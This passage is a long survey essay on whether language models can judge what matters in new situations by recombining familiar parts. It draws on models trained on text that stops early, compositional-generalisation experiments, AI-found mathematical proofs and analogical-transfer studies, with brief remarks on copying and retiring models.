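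They admit that they chose flight because the unlikely belief turned out to be right, and that such beliefs are hard to tell from delusions beforehand. Their picture of language models is also too simple. A model that has to predict what Copernicus's followers will write next needs some grasp of their reasoning, however few of them there are, and a user can ask it to work out their case. It is less certain that the model would present their case without being asked.

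Flight is also less of a problem for the sufficiency claim than it first seems. Wings, gliders, engines and banking birds were all on record before 1903. LeConte's mistake resembles the CoinRun agent's, because every flier he looked at was powered by its own muscles, so his data couldn't show what a heavy body with an engine might do. He and the Wrights had the same familiar parts available and picked different ones, which is a problem for the third premise rather than the first. But the record lacked accurate figures for lift, and recombining Lilienthal's numbers would not have supplied them.

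### Models whose training text stops early

Researchers can now run something like the 1633 thought experiment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion words and word fragments of English from before 1931. The researchers measured how surprising descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. This measure rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie generated text doubting there would be a second world war and describing 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

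The model learned to write very short programs in Python, a language created decades after its cut-off. Given a few examples and a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus to a minus. This is recombination working on unfamiliar material. But the task specified what to produce, so the model didn't have to work out what was worth producing.

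*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes an attempt closer to Hassabis's question. An independent researcher, Michael Hla, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that had led to modern physics, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without following the connections. Hla had also given it the thought experiment about a man in a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity, so the model did not have to find everything that mattered by itself.

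These failures are weak evidence about the best models of 2026, which were trained on far more text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect enough old writing to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Successes would also be hard to interpret, because later facts get into the training text through misdated documents and modern footnotes. For example, Talkie can give some details about the United Nations, which was founded in 1945.

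Another way to stop a model relying on what it remembers is to disguise the history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this with a fairly small model, which had to identify which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of the evidence. One pair was dark energy and grey dust, as reasons why distant exploding stars look faint. The experiment used three historical episodes and two invented ones, with twelve trials of each. The model was right 87% of the time when the episodes had their usual names, 48% when the names were replaced, and 53% when the statistics were removed as well. Guessing would give 50%. The model seems to have been remembering most of the answers rather than judging them. The exception was Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's ether, which it got right every time even in disguise, but five episodes are too few to explain why.

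Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models are structurally unable to make discoveries like Einstein's. Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by generalising from observations, and he couldn't have deduced its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. He needed abduction, proposing a hypothesis to explain something puzzling, which Zahavy thinks models lack. His argument shows that Einstein did more than generalise and deduce, but not that training on text can never produce abduction. Humphries reports that GPT-6.2 Astra forms its own hypotheses when it works on open historical problems, which is already a modest form of abduction.

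Models can find answers that are newer than their training text. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. The models recovered some answers that became known only after their cut-off dates. They recovered more when more of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once, which suggests that many other facts were missing from the data.

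The same research shows what these discoveries cost. Between what the data settle and what they make absurd lies a frontier of plausible guesses. If each guess has a probability p of being true, a model that draws on the frontier should expect

p ÷ (1 − p)

discoveries for every falsehood. At p = 1/2 that is one for one, and at p = 1/10 it is one discovery for every nine falsehoods. A model that never went beyond the record would avoid these errors, but it would also discover nothing.

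In those experiments, however, the researchers had specified the properties they wanted. People also supplied the prompts and datasets for *Kosmos* (2025), an AI research system that in two runs reproduced findings its underlying models could not have read about. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes a method that comes closer to testing relevance. A system reads the scientific literature up to a fixed date and suggests questions, and its score depends on what the field did in the next five years. This is a fair test of whether a program can predict what scientists will care about. But a system that had told physicists in 1890 to study how birds turn would have scored badly, because physicists did not take up the question within five years.

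### Copying, memory loss and retirement

AI models are themselves in situations with no close human precedent. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run thousands of conversations at once. The model may retain nothing from a conversation after it ends. Its developer can retire it, store the weights and restart it years later. Nobody knows whether any of this matters to the model, or whether anything can, but developers already have to decide what to do.

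The closest human analogy for a model's retirement is death, in which several things happen together. Experience stops, memories are lost, projects end, other people grieve, and nobody comes back. Retirement separates these, since users may grieve for a model that its developer could restart tomorrow. The human record contains a few cases where only some of them happen, which might help as the 2% of altered levels helped the CoinRun agent. Amnesia takes away memories without ending a life, and a general anaesthetic stops experience for a few hours. These cases suggest that permanence accounts for much of what people fear about death, but they involve people who have bodies, and families waiting for them.

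Copying is closer to Ord's problem, because every person so far has existed once at a time. Suppose a developer shuts down 10,000 simultaneous conversations with one model and keeps the weights. Something has ended 10,000 times if each running conversation counts, but nothing has been lost if only the weights count. For a human, the two ways of counting always give the same answer, so experience with humans can't show which is right. Philosophers such as Derek Parfit have written about imaginary people who are duplicated, and a model can learn from those discussions, but the philosophers disagree.

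Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models, which sets out the character and values the company wants them to have, asks Claude to treat itself as a new kind of entity. When Claude thinks about memory or continuity, the constitution asks it to explore what those ideas mean for something like itself instead of assuming that its case mirrors a human's. It doesn't tell Claude to discard the human record, which it says shaped Claude deeply. So the advice is to keep the familiar parts but distrust the most obvious way of combining them, and the hard step of working out how they do fit together remains. Anthropic has also committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Like the choices of Armstrong's prudent agent, this commitment serves more than one hypothesis about what matters, but it doesn't serve the hypothesis that each conversation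 counts.

### Old words for new cases

A supporter of the sufficiency claim can reply that it turned out to be possible to describe all these cases in old terms. Even the problem of copying took only a few ordinary sentences to state. But like the explanations people give after any surprise, this reply supports only the first premise, which none of the three mechanisms refutes.

Familiar terms could also describe the wrong answers. "Go to the right" is as familiar as "get the coin", and "heavy things can't fly" was more familiar than the Wrights' account of steering. In each case the reasoner could have put together both descriptions beforehand, but couldn't have told from the record which to act on. The reply would be stronger if its supporters committed to one description before the outcome was known, as the Wrights did when they named the problems they had to solve.

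They can add that when two descriptions conflict, people know to run a test or ask someone. That is true, and a reasoner who notices the conflict is much safer than one who doesn't. But the claim is then that familiar parts are enough to find out what matters, rather than enough to judge it. The Wrights could find out with a wind tunnel, and an assistant can ask the laptop's owner about the recording. It is much less clear what anyone could measure, or who they could ask, to learn whether 10,000 copies of a model count as one or as 10,000.

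## How far language models get by combining what they know

To test directly whether language models can work out what matters in a new situation from its parts, researchers would need agreed answers for thousands of such situations. Most researchers have tested something simpler, compositional generalization, which is the ability to handle a new combination of parts after meeting the parts only separately or in other combinations. A program can mark these tests because the answers are definite, such as a list of numbers or a pair of words. A model that failed them could hardly be trusted to work out what matters when a situation combines grief with irreversibility, though a model that passed might still get it wrong.

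### Early tests

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni started much of this work in 2018 with SCAN, a set of simple commands that a neural network had to turn into actions. They trained networks on commands such as "walk twice" with several verbs, but on "jump" only by itself. The networks then usually failed at "jump twice". A child who knows what "twice" means would have no trouble with it, so the result seemed to support Fodor and Pylyshyn's doubts about neural networks.

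In 2023 Lake and Baroni largely answered their own objection. They trained a network on a long series of small tasks, a method called meta-learning, and changed the meanings of made-up words from one task to the next. Remembering a word's meaning from an earlier task didn't help, so the network did well only if it learned to combine the meanings it had just seen. After training, it combined new made-up words about as systematically as people do. Neural networks can therefore combine parts, and the earlier ones failed because of how they were trained.

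*Faith and Fate*, also from 2023, tested language models on problems with many steps, such as multiplying long numbers. Nouha Dziri and colleagues represented each problem as a graph in which the result of one step feeds into the next. Accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew, and they argued that the models were matching pieces of calculations from their training data rather than following a procedure. The results are out of date as a measure of what language models can do, since models now write out long chains of reasoning, run code and prove hard theorems. But newer experiments have again found errors that build up over many steps.

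Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal offered a more hopeful theory the same year. They treated each passage of text as using several skills, such as metaphor and everyday physics. If their assumptions hold, a model that gets better at predicting text in general must also get better at combining skills, including in combinations its training text never contained. The Skill-Mix test checks this by picking a topic and several skills at random, then asking the model for a few sentences on that topic that use all the skills. GPT-4 did well enough with five skills that Arora and his colleagues thought it must be making new combinations, since no training text could contain most of the possible sets of five.

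GPT-4 is long obsolete, but Skill-Mix was always a fairly lenient test. The skills only have to appear side by side, so a mistake with one needn't affect the others. The prompt also names every skill the model should use.

### Practising steps and practising sequences

Combining operations is harder when one works on the result of another. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach models to do this. The researchers first taught a model functions that alter strings of letters, giving each function a meaningless name. They then rewarded the model for solving problems that applied one function to the output of another. It learned to combine pairs of functions it had not seen together and to solve longer chains than it had practised. The skill also carried over to a different kind of task, provided the model already knew that task's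 separate operations.

What the model practises matters a great deal. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used tasks about data structures, the forms in which programs store information. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3. Counting from zero, that gives 1, 2, 4, 3. A composed task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3. One copy of a small model practised only single steps, and another only sequences. Both trained on problems of size 5 to 10 and were tested on sizes up to 30.

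Training on single steps improved accuracy on those steps but gave little or no gain on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved both. The gap was widest on calculations that split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. Every version of the model was nearly perfect on the single steps of these calculations, but as the whole problem got larger, the accuracy of the version trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero.

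He and colleagues proved a bound that helps to explain this:

probability of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε.

Here ε is the error rate on single steps like those in training, and C measures how well these cover the steps that come up in the middle of a long task. Even with the best possible coverage, C equals the number of steps. With 30 steps and a 1% error rate, the model might therefore fail up to 30% of the time. (If the errors are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.)

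Poor coverage is much worse. Suppose one kind of step makes up a thousandth of the training examples but comes up in every long task, and the model always gets it wrong but gets every other step right. Its error rate on single steps is only 0.1%, yet it fails every long task. So a reasoner can know the parts well on average and still fail, because combining them produces versions of the parts that seldom occur alone.

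The researchers also gave the copy trained on sequences some tasks that required skills it had not learned. Some tasks extended a one-dimensional problem to several dimensions. Others hid a familiar structure inside a story about clinic appointments or travel between galaxies, so the model had to recognise the structure before its training could help. Performance on these tasks improved only modestly. The main model was small, and He and colleagues deliberately left out models with heavy training in reasoning, so the results are better evidence about the training method than about the best models of 2026.

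### Recognising that two things go together

The composed tasks about lists stated which operations to apply and in what order. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), models had to work that out from examples. In one of the paper's nine tasks, a star before two words means to replace each with its opposite, so "* Dry Lie" gives "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words means to swap them, so "Sad Less #" gives "Less Sad". The prompt contained examples of each operation alone, and usually a few of both together. The model then had to answer "* Rich Humble #", and the right answer was "Proud Poor".

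Across 12 openly available models, adding more examples of the separate operations to the prompt usually lowered accuracy on tasks that combined them. When the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of one model, Llama-13B, fell by 7.5%. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and they chose an operation more often when the prompt contained more examples of it. Examples of the full combination helped, but adding the intermediate steps to those examples did not reliably help further, because a model could match an operation to the wrong step. Accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote each single-operation example as a combined one, with a special symbol marking the missing step.

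The models could already find the opposite of a word, and the examples showed what both signs meant. But the models failed to recognise that the question called for both operations, so the third premise of the sufficiency claim failed on a very small scale. Most of these models date from 2023 or 2024, and a current one would probably find the puzzle easy. A better model could still plausibly fail in the same way on a harder case, by following the most frequent pattern in its context. For example, when an assistant reaches the mother's recording just after deleting 200 old installers, its context contains a long run of routine deletions.

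### Letting software divide the task

A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that a good harness can do much of the combining. The design they favour keeps a long document outside the model. The model writes a short program that splits the document, sends the pieces to fresh copies of the model and combines their answers. Each copy gets a familiar kind of piece even when the whole task is new, so the design comes close to putting the sufficiency claim into practice.

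The harness works well when tasks share a structure. The researchers trained a model in it on short tasks only and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. The model's scores on the long versions rose roughly in step with its scores on the short ones. Without the harness, the same model mastered the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. Practice also carried over between subjects. A model that had learned to find texts with a similar writing style got better at finding analogous maths problems, because both tasks involve comparing and ranking many items.

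Much less carried over when the new tasks did not share a structure with the old ones. On eight harder benchmarks, practice on the short tasks raised a stronger model's average score from 46.1 to only 48.5. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 5.5, a more capable model, separate material from each benchmark and asked it to find a way of dividing up the task and write artificial practice problems that called for the same division. Reinforcement learning on these problems raised the average to 52.9, and training on worked solutions to them raised it to 58.5. A better decomposition clearly helped, but the model being trained didn't find it unaided. Claude Opus 5.5 supplied it, using material from the benchmarks on which that model would be tested.

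In another experiment, the trained model had to solve four tasks in a row, drawn from a set that it solved 97.5% of the time when given one at a time. It finished all four 55.2% of the time, compared with the roughly 90% (0.975⁴) expected if doing them in a row added no difficulty. After further training to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself, it finished all four 77.5% of the time. Without that further training, a written hint to do the same thing lowered its success rate from 55.2% to 47.2%.

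Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab call a piece of a task familiar if a model can reasonably respond to it, whether or not the training data contained anything like it. That is a sensible working definition for engineers, but with this definition, the harness's success can't show that the pieces were familiar in the sense the sufficiency claim requires.

### Using an operation and gaining one

Suppose a program can do two things to a string of letters, reverse it and double it. From "ab" it can make "ba", "abab", "baba" and any number of longer strings, most of which nobody has written down. But it will never produce a "c", because neither operation introduces a new letter. Replacing every "a" with a "c" is a new operation for this program, and no combination of the other two will produce it.

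An operation counts as new if no sequence of the old ones has the same effect. By this test, Yuan and colleagues' model learned to combine functions but gained no function that couldn't be built by chaining the ones it already knew. The stories about clinics and galaxies probably required more than chaining known operations.

The test is hard to apply because nobody has a complete list of a language model's operations. And if the old operations are basic enough, nothing counts as new. A computer can carry out any program by combining a small set of instructions in the right order. Every proof in mathematics is likewise a series of permitted logical steps from accepted starting points. So when mathematicians call an idea new, they usually mean that without it, the right series of steps would have been too long or too unlikely for anyone to find. Research mathematics is a good place to see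 how far recombination can go, because experts argue about this after every major result.

### A geometry problem and a theory of numbers

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by changing the unit. In a large grid, a point away from the edges has 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrink the grid to a fifth of its size and those distances become 1, which gives about 6n pairs. By multiplying more primes together, Erdős found distances that occur more and more often, and reached about

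n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős believed that nothing could do substantially better, and most experts agreed.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved them wrong. OpenAI (2026) had tried the model, which was not built specially for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős's problems. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

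The construction comes from algebraic number theory. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Algebraic number theorists study many other systems that extend the whole numbers like this. The model used a series of larger and larger systems, each of which forms a regular lattice in a space made up of many planes. A great many numbers in the lattice have length 1 in every plane. The construction takes the lattice points within a fixed distance of the centre and flattens them onto one of the planes. Any two points that differ by one of these numbers end up exactly one unit apart.

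Most of this was in the literature already. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) traced the main ingredients to earlier papers and noted that coding theorists had used the same kind of series. But Sawin, one of the nine co-authors, explained why experts had little reason to combine these ingredients. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one other number system and take more and more of its points. This gives Erdős's bound again whichever system one picks, so the choice of system seems not to matter. Fixing the primes within a single system can't beat the bound either. The bound improves only when one fixes the primes and enlarges the system at the same time, so the two changes interact, like the two household cleaners. Someone who had tried each change separately would have had evidence that neither was worth pursuing.

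Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample himself, using systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. According to Arul Shankar, who read the model's written reasoning, the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. It ran quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked methodically once it reached the right one. This is good evidence for the third premise, at least in mathematics, since nobody had told the model to use number theory or told it that the two changes belonged together.

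The nine disagree about how original this was. Shankar thinks the model had "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking, but that they had no particular reason to look. Both could be right if the originality lay in deciding where to look. Other people have also started using the combination. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that within a few days, related techniques solved other important problems.

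Another of the nine, Timothy Gowers, suggested measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints that an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t,

because someone without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" might be a one-bit hint, though it is worth more when everyone believes the opposite. Other hints would be to generalise Erdős's grid and to use number systems of growing size with a limit on the primes. Gowers's impression was that the whole list would be fairly short. On this measure, speed helps less than one might expect. A machine that tries ideas a thousand times as fast as a person can do without only about ten more bits of hints, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

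### Many ideas at great speed

By August 2026 OpenAI had announced solutions to ten more major problems. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called them extraordinarily impressive and tried to say what they had in common. Most of the famous results were examples or counterexamples, but he doubted that their logical form explained the models' success, since looking for something that exists is part of nearly all mathematical work. He pointed instead to the models' wide knowledge of mathematics and their speed, which lets them fail many times before they succeed. They would therefore do best on problems solved by trying many fairly standard ideas until one works. This seemed to fit the reactions of experts, who were often amazed at first but decided on closer inspection that a specialist with one small hint could have found the solution quite easily.

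Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed while working on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, and had 60 other copies of itself vet its approaches.

Gowers thought models still lacked a good "nose", the ability to sense which approaches are making progress and drop the others. A nose could matter because it shrinks the search. A search with 10 options at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible endings, but someone who can rule out eight of the ten options every time has only 2²⁰, or about a million. Having a nose means judging which ideas are relevant, and Gowers gave two reasons why training might not teach this. Published proofs leave out the failed attempts that models could learn it from, and a model that can search widely has less need to learn it. He also expected models to improve quickly, and thought they might well acquire a nose within a year or two.

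Gowers would be confident that a model had got past standard ideas if it produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. That problem asks how many points can be chosen from a certain finite space with no three in a line. The solution greatly improved on all earlier bounds, used a method unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and led to a burst of further work. The model's method should also be hard to find by accident and seem natural in hindsight. He admits that this criterion is hard to apply, because an idea that surprises every expert may still have come from an obscure paper in the training data.

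*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), a Schneier on Security essay from the same month, reaches a similar conclusion. It sorts the AI results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and finds no case in which an AI developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. But it counts recognising an unexpected connection as a form of creativity, and predicts that the gap will close sooner rather than later.

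Another result fits this picture less well. Nature reported that an AI tool had solved Erdős problem 1196 with a strategy that surprised specialists. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman compared it to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". If he is right, the experts' sense of what was promising had led them away from a good idea, and a searcher with less of that sense had an advantage.

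### Seventeen million lines

A much larger result followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis had been open for more than 150 years. It concerns the zeros of a certain function and puts tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). That is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the day after the announcement.

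It is harder to say whether the proof contains a new concept. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components. The difficulty lies in one estimate about sums over primes, and fairly well-understood steps lead from there to the hypothesis. The estimate uses tools with familiar names, including theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. But the proof chains together about √x theta lifts, where x is the size of the numbers involved, so it uses about a thousand for numbers around a million. Repeating one operation is the simplest kind of composition that He and colleagues studied, but somebody still had to think of repeating this one so many times and making the number of repetitions depend on x.

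According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Zador compared five computer-checked proofs, three of them by people, using a program to sort their steps into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on the most fields, 12, and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, 29%. This fits the view that models succeed by combining ideas from distant fields. But Zador is not a mathematician, and the program relied on the names of files and results. It also had to put every file into one of the 35 existing fields, so the method could not have detected a new field even if the proof had created one.

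Terence Tao had said in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. So far a new connection looks more likely, but nobody has read the whole proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The code could contain a new concept as a definition with an unremarkable name. Researchers could look for it by searching for definitions that a large part of the proof relies on and that match nothing in the literature.

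Commentators disagree about what the Riemann proof achieved. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember it as the moment when AI overtook them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people understanding, which this one does not. The theorem is true either way, but De Toffoli and Duede's objection bears on Gowers's criterion. A method can't seem natural in hindsight until someone understands it, so the proof has neither met his criterion nor failed it. The proof was also joint work, since Alpöge had chosen which ideas to combine before Claude, in words that McBurnett quotes, "far outpaced" him.

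### Who chose the problem

A mathematician searching for a proof has to judge which of many thousands of known results bear on it, and language models are now very good at this. Mistakes are also safer in mathematics than in most other situations. A wrong idea wastes only time, because the proof doesn't go through, and Claude could fail 650 times without harming anyone. An assistant that deletes the only copy of a recording can't try again, and no program will detect the mistake.

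The standard of success was also fixed. Erdős had said in print that either a proof or a disproof would earn his prize, and a Lean checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of whether the theorem is interesting. By contrast, the laptop's owner wanted more space but had not said what else she wanted.

Counting successes on lists of problems also leaves out the failures. In Alon and colleagues' paper, Wood warns that the unit-distance result does not show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. Daniel Litt observes that mathematicians pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results came from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. People had already decided that the questions on those lists were worth asking. Gowers guesses that AI will soon also be good at asking interesting questions and formulating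 definitions, which would be closer to judging what matters.

Thomas Bloom listed four conditions that all had to be met to find the unit-distance counterexample. A good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, think that other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough of the relevant theory to finish the job. Bloom writes that the AI met all four, but OpenAI had met the first one for it by giving it the problem.

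## Do language models carry a lesson from one case to a different-looking one?

For Erdős's geometry problem, OpenAI's model found the ideas it needed in number theory, where most experts had not thought it worth looking. In everyday life, people draw on distant subjects mostly by analogy. Psychologists call it analogical transfer when someone uses a solved case (the source) to solve one that looks different (the target). If language models can do this reliably, a single precedent could guide them through a situation that looks different but has a similar underlying structure. People are the natural benchmark, even though they often fail to think of a suitable source.

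### The general and the tumour

In the radiation problem, a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, a doctor must treat a malignant stomach tumour but cannot operate. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet.

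Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story with much the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that let small groups pass and blow up under a large force. So the general divides his army, sends each group down a different road, and has them all arrive together. The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the rays. (The match isn't perfect, because the mines threaten the army itself, while the rays threaten the tissue around them.)

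In one experiment, 27 students memorised the general's story and two unrelated ones for what they thought was a memory test, then tried to solve the radiation problem. The experimenters told 12 of them that one of the stories might help. In another experiment, 37 students memorised only the general's story and got the hint later.

| What the students had to go on | Students | Found the converging rays |
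|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| General's story and two others, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| General's story and two others, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| General's story alone, before the hint | 37 | 43% |
| General's story alone, after the hint | 37 | 76% |

Both groups recalled about the same amount of the story, so forgetting doesn't explain the gap between 20% and 92%. Of the three students who succeeded without the hint, two gave incomplete solutions and said they had not considered using the stories. The groups were small, but *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) gives similar figures for a typical experiment: about 10% succeed with no source, 30% with a source but no hint, and 75% after a hint.

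Holyoak and Koh propose that each feature a person notices in a problem activates memories that share it, and a memory comes to mind once enough of these cues add up. A tumour reminds people of hospitals and surgeons, but almost nothing about it reminds them of a fortress. Once the two cases are side by side, the surface differences matter much less, because the person can match goals and causes. The best cues for searching memory would be the features that affect the solution, but a person who doesn't yet understand the problem can't reliably identify them. This is a practical form of the circularity argument.

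As in Trench and Minervino's experiment with film plots, people do much better when the source also looks like the target. Holyoak and Koh tested students whose psychology textbook explained the radiation problem. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students were asked how to mend the filament of a sealed lightbulb with a laser that would shatter the glass at full strength. A laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is, and 81% of the students thought of converging lasers, compared with 10% of students who used other textbooks.

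Comparing two stories also helps people apply a lesson to a new problem. In 1983 Gick and Holyoak had some students read two stories about convergence, such as the general's and one about fighting a fire from several sides, and describe how they were alike. These students solved the radiation problem more often than those who had read only one story, both before and after a hint. They had probably formed a general idea of convergence that they could apply without recalling either story. A language model has trained on far more than two stories of most kinds, which is some reason to expect it to do better than a student who has read only one.

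### GPT-3 reads the general's story

The dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy began with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that is now outdated. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested it on the radiation problem. When GPT-3 was given the problem alone, its answer was to inject a radiation source into the tumour. When the prompt included the general's story, its answer was to use converging rays, and it correctly listed which parts of the story matched which parts of the problem. When the prompt also contained two irrelevant stories, it gave the injection answer again, until the researchers told it to consider the stories.

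That is very close to how the students behaved, but the evidence comes from only a handful of trials. Repeating the test on a current model would not be useful, because textbooks print the problem with its solution.

GPT-3 could also map a case correctly and still fail to use it to solve a new problem. In one task designed for children, it was given a story about a genie moving jewels between bottles, then asked how to move gumballs into a bowl that was out of reach. GPT-3 could match the parts of the story to the parts of the task, but the contraptions it proposed made no mechanical sense.

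On larger sets of puzzles, GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most types, including word pairs, grids of digits and letter strings like Copycat's. It did worse than the students at recognising which of two stories had the same pattern of cause and effect as a third. Webb and colleagues concluded that training on text had given it a general ability to reason by analogy.

### A shuffled alphabet

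Critics suspected that GPT-3 had met similar puzzles in its training text. To check, Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave it letter strings based on an alphabet in a new order, which they printed in the prompt. The first 14 letters were:

x y l k w b f z t n j r q a

In one of their puzzles, x y l k changes to x y l b, and the solver has to change t n j r in the same way. Only the last letter changes, from the fourth letter of this alphabet to the sixth, so the rule is to move the last letter on by two places. The letter r is twelfth and a is fourteenth, so the answer is t n j a. Someone who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would move r on to t and answer t n j t.

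GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six puzzle types, while the scores of 121 students stayed high. It did well on the other two types, but those only required deleting a repeated letter or putting the given letters in order.

Two critics had found the same weakness, and the original team answered both in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024). They argued that the puzzles test counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in a list. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it did about as well as people; without code, it did significantly worse. It used the code only to look up positions, without being told to. Nearly half of GPT-4's errors (46%) followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in an earlier experiment. The test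 with code covered only 120 puzzles, but it is a good reason not to treat every failure on a shuffled alphabet as a failure of analogy.

Counting doesn't explain everything, though. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) compared people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several kinds of altered puzzle. With shuffled alphabets, people stayed accurate on the simplest puzzles while the models' scores fell sharply, and everyone did poorly on the complicated ones. Moving the blank in the digit grids from its usual place in the bottom right-hand corner made no difference to people but greatly lowered the models' scores. In the story puzzles, the order of the answers affected the models' choices but not people's. Neither moving the blank nor reordering the answers calls for much extra counting.

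Lewis and Mitchell neither tested models trained to reason at length nor asked for step-by-step reasoning. Current models reason in this way and can run code, so the best of them should no longer have much trouble with a shuffled alphabet. Small models can still make mistakes with the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested versions of Gemma and Qwen. After two examples, both could usually move the last letter of a string one place forward in the alphabet, but they had more trouble moving the first letter one place back, and Gemma got that letter right only 23.6% of the time.

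### Right answers from the wrong rule

In all these tests, researchers score the answer and infer the reasoning from it. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) gave models, including OpenAI's o3, grid puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside" or "above", and asked for the rule they had used as well as the answer. When the grids were presented as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their rules relied more often than people's did on surface details that happened to fit the examples. When the grids were presented as images, the models' accuracy dropped sharply, but many of their rules still captured the intended idea.

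Suppose the intended rule is to keep the largest shape, and in every example the largest shape also has the colour with the highest code number. A model that keeps the shape with the highest number gets every example right but will fail when a smaller shape has that colour. The CoinRun agent made the same kind of mistake. This matters for precedents because a model with a perfect record would carry the wrong lesson to the next case. A model's stated rule may not fully reflect what it did, but the mismatch in the images suggests that accuracy alone can overstate or understate how well a model has grasped the intended rule.

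### Finding a relation and then using it

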